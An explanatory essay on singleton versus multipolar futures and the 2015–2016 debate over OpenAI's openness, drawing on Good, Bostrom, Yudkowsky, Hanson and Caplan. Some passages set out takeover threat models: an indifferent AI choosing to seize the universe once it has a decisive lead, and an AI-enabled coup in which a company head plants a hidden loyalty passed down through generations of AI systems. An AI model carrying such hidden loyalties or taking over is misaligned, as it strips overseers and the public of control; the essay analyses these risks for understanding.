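# Singleton and multipolar outcomes: the theory behind the 2015–2016 debate on AI openness

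## The question behind the 2015 case for open AI

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit artificial intelligence research company. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, planned to give its research away. One reason they gave was that the world would be safer with many AIs controlled by many people than with one AI far more powerful than everything else, because the AIs of well-meaning people could then contain those of the occasional bad actor.

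The claim assumes that many AIs of similar strength could exist, which is not obvious. Cars and computers come in competing versions of roughly equal quality. Since the 1990s, a small group of writers had argued over whether advanced AI would too, or whether the first project past some threshold would stay ahead of all the others permanently. In that case, sharing code beforehand might change who won, but there would still be only one winner. Most of this writing is older than OpenAI and has little to do with publishing source code, but the founders' safety claim depends on how the question is answered.

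OpenAI covered the point in half a sentence of its own announcement, which on its website (OpenAI, 2015) gives the aim that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out, the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same longer wording a day later, so OpenAI seems to have dropped "safely" afterwards. The original wording gave OpenAI more room to hold something back.

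### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The argument concerns machines far beyond any that existed in 2015. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. It could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because, although they can do things no individual can, they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

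The idea that machines might reach this level largely without human help goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

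Good thought the explosion was unquestionable. Later writers mostly thought it depended on how much each improvement helps with the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the physics of a uranium pile to explain this. One neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below one, and grows exponentially if k is above one. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from it.

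For AI, k is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an improvement yields when someone, or the AI itself, uses it to build better AI. If k is one half, each round of work brings half the gain of the round before, and the total levels off at twice the first gain. Yudkowsky calls this a "fizzle". If k is slightly above one, progress compounds steadily, much as the world economy has done, which he calls "combustion". He reserves "explosion" for a k well above one with short rounds. He says the comparison is only an illustration, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

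Good's definition also includes more abilities than an intelligence explosion requires. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could start one by being very good at computer science, even if it were still poor at, say, charming people.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff could begin a century from now and still take less than a week, so predicting when advanced AI will arrive is not enough to predict how fast takeoff will be.

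In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The divisions are rough, but they correspond to what anyone else could do in the meantime. A legislature can respond to a change that unfolds over twenty years, but not to one that happens in an afternoon.

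"Hard takeoff" is an older name for a fast takeoff, though people have used it loosely. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex a few days after OpenAI's launch, uses it for a sudden jump in what AI can do, relative to the research progress that went into it. Alexander imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A month is longer than Bostrom's fast takeoff allows, and a cow is below human level, where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Alexander was describing how sudden the jump is, whereas Bostrom was describing how long it takes. The two usually go together in this literature, but a writer may have only one in mind.

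### Two problems, and what counts as openness

The founders' remark about bad actors concerns what people would do with powerful AI, not whether anyone could direct it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes these two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the individuals or institutions that hold such AI to use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence has solved the control problem, but everyone else still faces the political problem. A charity with excellent motives might build an AI that pursues something its designers never meant. Alexander complained that everybody in the OpenAI interview discussed who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave".

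By default, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about the algorithms and scientific ideas behind them. A lab can also be open about its data, its safety techniques, the capabilities of its systems, or its goals. It could, for example, publish all its safety techniques but keep its most capable code private. Bostrom treats these kinds of openness separately because their strategic effects differ.

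Openness also comes in degrees. When OpenAI launched, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their latest work at conferences and sometimes releasing the code. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines a lab with webcams and microphones always running, so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised far less than that, saying it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

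### Speed, locality and the number of powers

The question of whether many AIs of similar strength could exist contains at least three separate questions, which the debate often treated as one. The first is speed, meaning how long takeoff lasts. The second is locality. Takeoff is local if the gains accumulate inside one project, and distributed if they spread across many projects that trade with and copy one another. The third is how many powers remain at the end. The result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, in which one agency can stop every challenger, or a multipolar outcome, in which several powers remain and none can control the rest.

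People easily confused these three questions because Yudkowsky's word "foom" means a takeoff that is both fast and local, and he expected it to produce a singleton. Someone who accepts or rejects foom as a whole answers all three at once.

However, growth can be very fast and widely shared and still be followed by a single power at the top. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy that can run emulations, or "ems": human minds copied from scanned brains and run as software. Anyone could then add skilled workers by buying more computers. By Yudkowsky's account, the world economy in this model doubles in a matter of months. If it doubled every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year, with no single project at the centre of the boom. Suppose the governments and firms that survive the boom then set up a democratic world republic with enough power to enforce its decisions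 on everyone. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts such a republic as one kind of singleton.

Hanson's model describes an economic speed-up rather than a takeoff in the strict sense, since no mind in it is smarter than a human. Yudkowsky sketched a distributed scenario that does involve smarter minds. In it, many AI projects have systems similar enough to exchange code and algorithms, each project earns more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it, and the laggards keep catching up. He contrasted this with an extremely local takeoff, in which the leading projects keep their work secret and one of them turns a seven-day lead into a very large one. He added that the two scenarios differ in many ways, and that these differences might not occur together in reality. He and Hanson could not agree on, among other things, how far very high speed would force the gains into one place.

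### The people and the texts

Few people took part in the argument, and they read one another closely. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came to the field with a master's degree in physics. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who says he reacts to most economists' new research with "Eh, maybe" and then forgets it, but reacts to Hanson's with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

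The sequence begins with Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy*. Hanson asked what would happen if people learned to copy a brain into a computer before they learned to write a human-level AI from scratch. Copying a brain would be like moving a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. It would require a good model of each small brain unit and a record of how the units connect, but very little knowledge of the brain's larger organisation. These "uploads", which he later called "ems", could multiply as fast as factories made hardware for them. He expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise. In 1998, along with the growth model, he produced "Burning the Cosmic Commons", a paper about a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are competing for.

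Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His article "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considered evolutionary paths that might lead to a deeply undesirable future. *What is a Singleton?*, written in 2005 and published in 2006, described the kind of world order that could avoid those paths. The short note was based on informal remarks he had published in 2002 and cited Hanson's space race as one of the things a singleton could prevent.

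Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Hanson in 2008. Late that year they argued there over whether AI would foom, in posts such as Yudkowsky's "Singletons Rule OK" and Hanson's "Total Tech Wars". James Miller and Carl Shulman, a researcher who later worked with both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, each contributed a guest post. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011. In 2013 they collected the posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

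Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and brought the subject to many more readers. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that one of the book's main premises had the same big problem he had found in Yudkowsky's views, and that Bostrom, who focused on control, hardly mentioned the problem in 300 pages.

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Alexander published his reply on Slate Star Codex on 17 December and referred readers to Bostrom's book for the full case. He was puzzled that some people who had read Bostrom were backing the new company, and hoped they knew something he did not.

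Bostrom circulated his paper on openness in 2016 and published it in *Global Policy* in May 2017. In it he quotes Musk's remark that the best defence against misuse of AI is to let as many people as possible have it, and cites Hanson's 1994 article and his own from 2004. As far as he knew, no academic work had yet addressed openness in AI directly.

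## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. At a minimum, the agency would have the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since it cannot tax the world's population and could not stop a large member state that decided to defy it.

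The extent of the domain depends on which other powers are within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

No agency could literally prevent every threat. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) gives the example of the heat death of the universe, after which no agency could process information. The vacuum of space might also decay into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The objection is sound but only slightly weakens the concept. By the blog's definition, no agency can bring about an inevitable threat of this kind, which excludes rivals, rebels and invaders. The definition of a singleton still works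 if "threats" means threats from other agents, which are the ones that matter in the argument about AI.

### What counts as one

A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic both meet the definition of a singleton. A superintelligent machine also meets it if nothing else is strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Another example is an uploaded human mind that becomes superintelligent and takes over the world. In his 2008 reply to Hanson's *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky added a galactic operating system whose root account, which has total control, can be used only with an 80% majority vote of the population.

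A singleton could contain many people and groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy. If the singleton were a machine, it might only guarantee security and carry out a few other minimal tasks, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand.

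Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. The first is a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, even selfish people have a reason to join, because they lose out if they don't. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it also prescribes enough to coordinate what world society does as a whole. The second is a world in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold basically the same values. The values and the people who hold them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense.

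The last case, shared values, is the weakest. People with identical values can still disagree about facts, and in a crisis each may wait for someone else to act. As Bostrom describes the case, nothing in it would stop a newcomer with different values. Shared values would make it much easier to build an agency that can defeat challengers, but it is not obvious that they are such an agency themselves.

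### Whether one exists already

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, a reader challenged the concept of a singleton. Yudkowsky had written that he wanted a future in which no sadist could own a private star system full of captive minds. The reader thought this did not require a singleton, because a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the sadist with star-powered lasers. Another commenter replied that a widely shared moral code, with provisions for defending it, is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. The reader answered that if the definition is that broad, "we are already in a singleton" and nobody would object to keeping it.

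Bostrom's moral code has to be universal, enforceable and prescriptive enough to coordinate world society. People today share some morality and punish murderers, but they do not live in a singleton, because their morality does not stop states from running arms races and nobody can reliably punish a nuclear power. If the neighbours with lasers could deal with any offender anywhere, they would be living in a singleton.

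The definition therefore still holds, but it is vaguer, because a code can coordinate more or less of what people do and Bostrom does not say how much is enough. In his openness paper, he also describes a singleton as a regime that has solved the major global coordination and bargaining problems. A hundred states that had kept every important treaty for fifty years might meet that description, but they would meet the 2006 definition only if they could also stop a state that began to cheat. The 2006 definition is more useful for thinking about AI, where the question is whether anyone could stop a project that pulled ahead.

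### World government, a single AI and capture by a few

A world government in the ordinary sense is only one type of singleton, and the space colonies example shows that it may not be one. The number of AIs doesn't determine whether there is a singleton either. A world republic could run millions of AI systems and still be a singleton, and the world's only superintelligence is not a singleton if governments can still switch it off, or if it could take over but does not. Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local actor the *option* of becoming a singleton. He added that the definition implies nothing about whether the actor would take that option, or how it would treat everyone else if it did.

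The most important distinction for the debate on openness is between a singleton and small-group capture, in which a few people or one organisation decide the future. Bostrom expects openness to make both less likely, since it is harder for one developer to pull far ahead if everyone has the same algorithms, but he treats these as separate effects. Many people's wishes can shape the future under a singleton, so someone who wants everybody to have a say and arms races to end might well oppose capture and still want a singleton. Musk's worry about a small set of individuals having "AI superpower" is a reason to prevent capture, but not to avoid a singleton such as a democratic world republic.

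Capture can also happen without a singleton. Dictators already rule individual countries in a multipolar world, and advanced AI could make it easier to become a dictator. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a handful of people, or even one person, might do it. Today a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems able to do all of their work could be loyal to a single person. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company might secretly order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until some of these systems were running military equipment. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

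A would-be ruler could also hack into the army's existing robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that in a war between countries, a cyber-attack, unlike other kinds of attack, can give the attacker control of the enemy's military power as well as disabling it.

None of this requires one AI project to be far ahead of the others. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher if there is only one leading project, but still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. So even if AI is spread evenly among countries, a different dictator could seize power in each one.

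Capture could also come first and lead to a singleton. If AI had made one country much stronger than all the rest, the leaders of a coup there could end up controlling the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues similarly that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence and kept the AI under control, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a school of thought in which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI stops all rival programmes and dominates permanently. They quote Bostrom's definition of a singleton here, but add that the winning state might not stay stable internally.

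These arguments are about what could happen, and Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than that of 2025. Forethought's remedies fall between secrecy and publishing everything. AI companies would share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier. Forethought also advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

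### What a singleton could solve

What all singletons have in common, according to Bostrom, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such problems, everyone might gain from an agreement, but nobody can enforce one. He lists four that may matter especially for humanity's future:

- Arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war, and could end in extinction if they do.
- The wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson modelled.
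- Extreme inequality, if a state, an elite or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources.
- Evolution in a direction nobody would choose. A singleton could change which traits help their bearers to survive and multiply.

The inequality problem is awkward for defenders of singletons because the group with the lead might itself become the singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This supports setting up a singleton early and on good terms, but not letting the winner of a technology race become one.

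One of the 2008 commenters gave a further reason, based on moral uncertainty. People may discover that their present values are mistaken. A singleton can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a bad idea, but nobody can call back a wave of self-copying space colonists. However, a bad singleton probably would not want to dissolve itself.

Yudkowsky found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", but he did not strictly require a singleton. He wanted the future to have stable global properties that would prevent the race for space and the worst cruelties. If AI turned out to improve too slowly to take over, he would have wanted uploaded minds to set up a constitutional system under majority control.

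### The case against

When a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no other states left as there would be if a single state failed. Bostrom describes several ways in which a divided world limits the damage. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, or a neighbour may invade. Some of its people can leave. Technology and science filter in from abroad, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. None of these would work in a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises the loss of emigration, because people who suffered under a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

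Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. People could then still see examples of other ways to live, and perhaps move between societies. However, a singleton that later turned bad would have the power to abolish this variety.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail. With a bad singleton, they would fail because a singleton is by definition able to defeat every challenger.

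Creating a singleton could be dangerous too, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power, which was Hanson's main worry. He agreed that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind they wanted, but he was wary of the total war it might take to get one. He also thought that talk of winner-take-all technology could help start such a war, because a group that believes its rivals are fighting for total victory has reason to do the same. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky.

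Bryan Caplan examined the worst case, a lasting totalitarian world government. On Econlib in 2005, he previewed his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which later appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived so far. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether this short lifespan was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

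Caplan argued that a regime's survival depends on succession, because each generation of leaders must hand over to another that still believes in the regime. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those influences out. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the great technological one. In another passage from the chapter, on Econlib, he suggests that a regime could defend itself with genetic testing, without having to search for sceptical thoughts.

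AI might solve the succession problem more directly. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a dictator who gives an AI full control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, and instructs it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correction techniques would keep the goals from drifting. The regime would then not depend on successors who might lose faith in its goals.

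Caplan reported on Econlib (2008) that he put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a steady risk of 0.5% per century adds up to about 5% over ten centuries. Both are guesses. Caplan did not treat his as more than that, and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

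Caplan also feared that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes would become the excuse for world government. Bostrom later made the kind of argument that worried Caplan. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom says that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilisation against a wide range of dangers. He says the strength of this reason depends on how likely it is that such dangers exist, and then discusses the drawbacks. The two men agree that both risks are real and differ mainly on which is larger.

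### Whether power would corrupt it

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected in 2008, citing Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts absolutely. A single entity controlling the singleton would become corrupt, and the members of a controlling group would fight each other for power. The reader took no comfort in democracy, since democracies can also make disastrous mistakes and somebody has to write the first constitution. Eventually a tyrant would win and have complete control over the physical world, leaving little hope that freedom would return. The reader preferred competing powers, even with many casualties, because power would at least be divided some of the time.

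Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans", meaning that corruptibility is a specific human tendency and would be trivially easy to keep out of an AI. But he thought it would be hard to create an AI whose goals people could set at all, and hard to trust the people who set them.

The reply seems right, but it covers only a machine with well-chosen goals. In a world republic or a dictatorship, humans hold the power, so Acton's dictum still applies. A tyrant's machine might be worse if it were incorruptible, because nobody could bribe it or wear it down. An AI can also be dangerous even if power doesn't change its character. In the same debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that doesn't care about people and has just gained a decisive lead. In his illustrative figures, it would get 10 units of what it wants by trading and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it would take over.

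### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not, partly because of a historical trend towards larger organisations. People have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it leads to a single organisation at the top.

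Technology might help a singleton form. Better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, would make it easier to find and stop challengers, as would mind control, if anyone developed it. A project with a decisive lead in AI could also become a singleton by preventing others from catching up. Or support for a singleton might build gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

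Bostrom thought that wider use of cryptography, as more of life and the economy moved online, might make some singletons harder to form, especially those that rely on strong central control. A government that cannot read messages has more trouble finding conspirators. A singleton based on a shared code of conduct would depend less on reading messages, though it too would need a way to check compliance.

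The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. International organisations have multiplied, but states have mostly kept the final say, and their number has grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. The last step would also differ from the earlier ones because small groups often merged to face a common enemy, and a world state would have none. Catastrophes might push states to unite instead, but the two world wars produced organisations without the powers of a singleton.

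A better argument starts from Bostrom's remark that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable. If a singleton never collapsed and a divided world kept some chance of forming one, a singleton would eventually form. With a 1% chance each century, the probability that one had formed would pass one half after about 6,900 years. But division could also become permanent, because once independent colonies had spread far enough through space, a single agency might be unable to reach them all.

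The hypothesis also has no deadline. It would be true if the first superintelligent machine took over within a week, or if a treaty organisation slowly acquired the necessary powers over the next thousand years. Someone can therefore accept it and still expect several powers to survive the arrival of advanced AI.

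## What a multipolar outcome is and what could go wrong in it

A multipolar outcome is a future in which several powers remain after advanced AI arrives and none of them can control the rest. Bostrom (2014) spends one chapter of *Superintelligence* on it and describes a society of competing superintelligent agencies. The powers could be states, companies, AIs acting for themselves or clans of emulations, and there could be three or a billion. With only three, a lot depends on what each expects the other two to do, as in the Cold War. If there were a billion, no single one would matter much, and the outcome would depend on prices and on which kinds of agent multiply.

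Bostrom thought a singleton more likely in the long run. *Superintelligence 17*, a January 2015 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are likelier. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by the Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, calls the old picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". If the paper is right, it matters a great deal whether a world of many AIs would be a good one.

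### Why it is harder to predict

What happens under a singleton depends almost entirely on what the singleton wants. According to Bostrom, only three kinds of evidence can help predict what would happen: facts that no agent can change, such as the laws of physics; intermediate aims that nearly any agent would have, such as acquiring resources; and clues to the singleton's final goals.

With several powers, a forecaster could know all of their goals and still get the future wrong. Two states that both want peace may arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other. The forecaster also has to understand how the powers interact, which is a subject of game theory, economics and evolutionary theory. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) says that with a singleton people at least know what the task is, whereas with many AIs "we kind of have no real clue what's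 going on".

Competition makes a multipolar future easier to predict, because it limits what the competitors can do. A baker who has to match the cheapest loaf in town or close will charge about the same whether he is greedy or generous. Bostrom and Hanson could therefore predict some features of such a future without knowing what anyone in it wants. Most of their predictions sound bad, though Hanson did not think all of them were.

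### Wages when workers can be copied

Bostrom's chapter builds on the basic economic argument in Hanson's 1994 article on uploads. The argument assumes little regulation, secure property rights, and cheap digital minds that can do nearly any job.

Suppose a human programmer earns $400 a day, and a computer running an emulation of a good programmer costs $20 a day, including electricity. The first firm to run one makes $380 a day, so it runs more, and so do its rivals. As programming becomes plentiful, an extra day of it is worth less, perhaps $100 when there are a million copies and $20 when there are ten million. Firms stop there, because another copy would lose money. No copy can demand more than $20, since a replacement costs $20. A human who needs $40 a day for food and rent can no longer live by programming. If cheaper hardware then halves the cost of running a copy, the wage falls to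 $10.

One country could require that emulations earn at least $30, but Bostrom points out in his openness paper that production would shift to places with laxer rules, and that software can move much more easily than people can. It also doesn't help much if most people refuse to be copied on these terms. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next post, a commenter noted that some people would agree with hardly any assurances about what would happen to their copies. Firms need only a few such people, because they can make as many copies of them as they like.

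Economists often reply that machines have raised wages so far. Bostrom agrees that machinery has mostly complemented human labour, but says the same was once true of horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to almost 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. Some people might keep their jobs for a similar reason, if customers prefer human nurses or musicians. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, expects people who work well with machines to become very rich and to employ many of the others in personal services. He also says there will always be gains from trade, which is true, but a worker can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on.

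Unlike horses, people can own things. Bostrom estimates that owners receive about 30% of world income and workers the rest. If machines did all the work, owners would receive nearly 100% of a much larger total. In an economy that grew a thousandfold, $1,000 of savings might become $1 million. Pension funds would spread some of this wealth, and Bostrom thinks a single country could afford to give everyone on Earth a generous living wage. But some people have nothing to start with, and in Denmark and Sweden, 30% of the population reported debts larger than their assets.

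In this model wages collapse, but humans needn't be poor if their property is safe and their numbers don't grow too fast. The digital workers are in a worse position, because they can multiply in minutes. Bostrom compares this to the condition Thomas Malthus described, in which population grows until most people have just enough to survive. Sharing wealth equally would speed this up. If every new mind had a right to an equal share of a common fund, whoever made the most copies would collect the most money, and each share would shrink.

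Several people in the reading group suggested making each family of copies pay for its own members. A family of one and a family of 30,000 would each have one vote and one basic income, so nobody could gain by copying. A prudent family could then stay comfortable indefinitely. But most minds would still live in crowded families, because those families would have made the most copies. Someone would also have to protect the comfortable families from rivals that spent everything on competing with them. One commenter observed that almost any system works if there is an authority strong enough to enforce it, but that such an authority would be a singleton.

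### Minds that compete well

Low wages would matter less if the workers enjoyed their lives. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom worried that competition would gradually remove the kinds of mind that can enjoy anything, even as it produced ever more complex and intelligent minds.

*Superintelligence* shows how this could begin with ordinary business decisions. An emulation gets tired, so a firm might delete it each evening and start a rested copy the next morning. The copy would remember years of training, a pleasant holiday and a good night's sleep, and would be eager to start. It would not mind having one day to live, because firms would not have selected workers who minded. The owner could also adjust its mood and would choose whichever mood got the most work done. Bostrom does not claim to know whether this would be cheerful enthusiasm, in which case the emulation economy might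 be a kind of paradise, or a sullen fear of making mistakes.

Emulations might then specialise by outsourcing their mental work. One might send its arithmetic to a company that does nothing else, then hire another company to put its thoughts into words, and eventually let a third make its decisions. If emulations that kept doing these things themselves lost ground to more efficient rivals, the economy might become what Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", a society of linked modules, none of them a person and perhaps none of them conscious.

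A group with a small disadvantage will be vastly outnumbered if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two equally large groups of minds each earn 10% a year on what they own. One puts all its earnings into making more copies. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and friendship, so it grows by 9%. After 1,000 years, the first group is more than 9,000 times as large as the second.

This calculation assumes that the music lovers want their music now. If they mainly want the distant future to contain music, they can reinvest everything for a thousand years, grow by 10% like their rivals, and make music afterwards. Competition would then favour patience without changing their long-term aims. I think this is the best answer to Bostrom's argument, but it requires minds that can keep the same goals for a very long time and rivals that let them spend their savings afterwards. It also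 doesn't help anyone who lives in the meantime.

People sometimes object that evolution has already produced music, humour and love, so these must be useful. Bostrom suggests that many such things are ways of showing off qualities that others cannot easily check, as a peacock does with its tail. Advanced minds could instead have an auditor inspect their records or source code. A member of the reading group asked why men don't already court women with an app from an accounting firm that vouches for their wealth and fitness. The usual reply is that the first man to try it would look strange. If so, signals may be harder to replace than Bostrom's argument requires.

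We cannot infer from the long record of evolutionary progress that such progress was likely. Even if life had died out on 99.9999% of the planets where it began, the survivors on the others would look back on the same record.

### The race into space

Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" considers what space colonists would do where nobody owns anything yet and the first to arrive takes everything. On Earth, by contrast, land usually has an owner who can stop others from taking it.

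Suppose a star system would provide 100 units of energy to whoever gets there first. Two groups could agree to share it and each send a slow ship that uses 1 unit, leaving them 98 units to split. Without an agreement, each has a reason to build a slightly faster ship than the other, and faster ships use more energy. In the simplest economic model of such a race, both sides use energy but only the winner gets the star system. Two equally matched rivals in this model together use an average of 100 units, which is as much as the star system provides.

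The race would also affect who the colonists were. The groups at the frontier would descend from those that left earliest and travelled fastest, whatever they had originally wanted. A group that stopped to enjoy a star system would fall behind one that turned it into fuel and more ships.

A commenter under *Superintelligence 17* explained why even space is not large enough for everyone to avoid both poverty and racing. The volume that colonists can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because no ship can exceed the speed of light. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000 after departure, that volume grows at most eightfold, while a population that doubles every century grows about a thousandfold.

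In the 2008 discussion between Yudkowsky and Hanson, a reader raised a better objection, that colonisation might finish before much evolution could happen. Starting from one colony, it takes only about 73 doublings to reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars. That is too few for blind mutation to invent much, but enough to favour one existing type over another. If one colony in a thousand belonged to a type that left 10% more descendants in each generation, that type would make up about half of all colonies after 73 generations. The objection therefore rules out slow drift towards something alien, but the fastest-spreading groups could still win.

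### When attack is cheaper than defence

The arguments so far concern gradual losses, but Bostrom's openness paper adds a sudden one. At some level of technology, destroying things might become much cheaper than protecting them. His example is a microorganism that could devastate the natural environment and is inexpensive to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent powers, he would expect somebody to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, through blackmail that went wrong, or because they wanted the world to end.

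The risk of such a disaster grows with the number of powers. If each power has a 0.1% chance per year of causing one, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1% with ten powers and 63% with 1,000. These figures assume that the risks are independent and that nobody can stop an attack once it has begun.

If attacks are easy to defend against, additional powers may be useful, since each can help contain the damage. OpenAI's founders relied on a similar idea when they expected the AIs of well-meaning people to contain the others. Bostrom replies that nobody knows which technologies lie ahead. Biotechnology might favour defence, but cyberwarfare, drones or something that superintelligent AIs have yet to invent might not. A world that cannot coordinate is safe only if every new technology happens to favour defence. This danger seems to me the most serious of the four, because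 one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it does not depend on emulations or on thousands of years of selection.

### Moloch

Many people who followed the debate in 2015 knew these ideas from "Meditations on Moloch", an essay Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in 2014. Alexander used the name Moloch, after a god to whom people sacrificed their children, for competition that makes everyone give up what they value.

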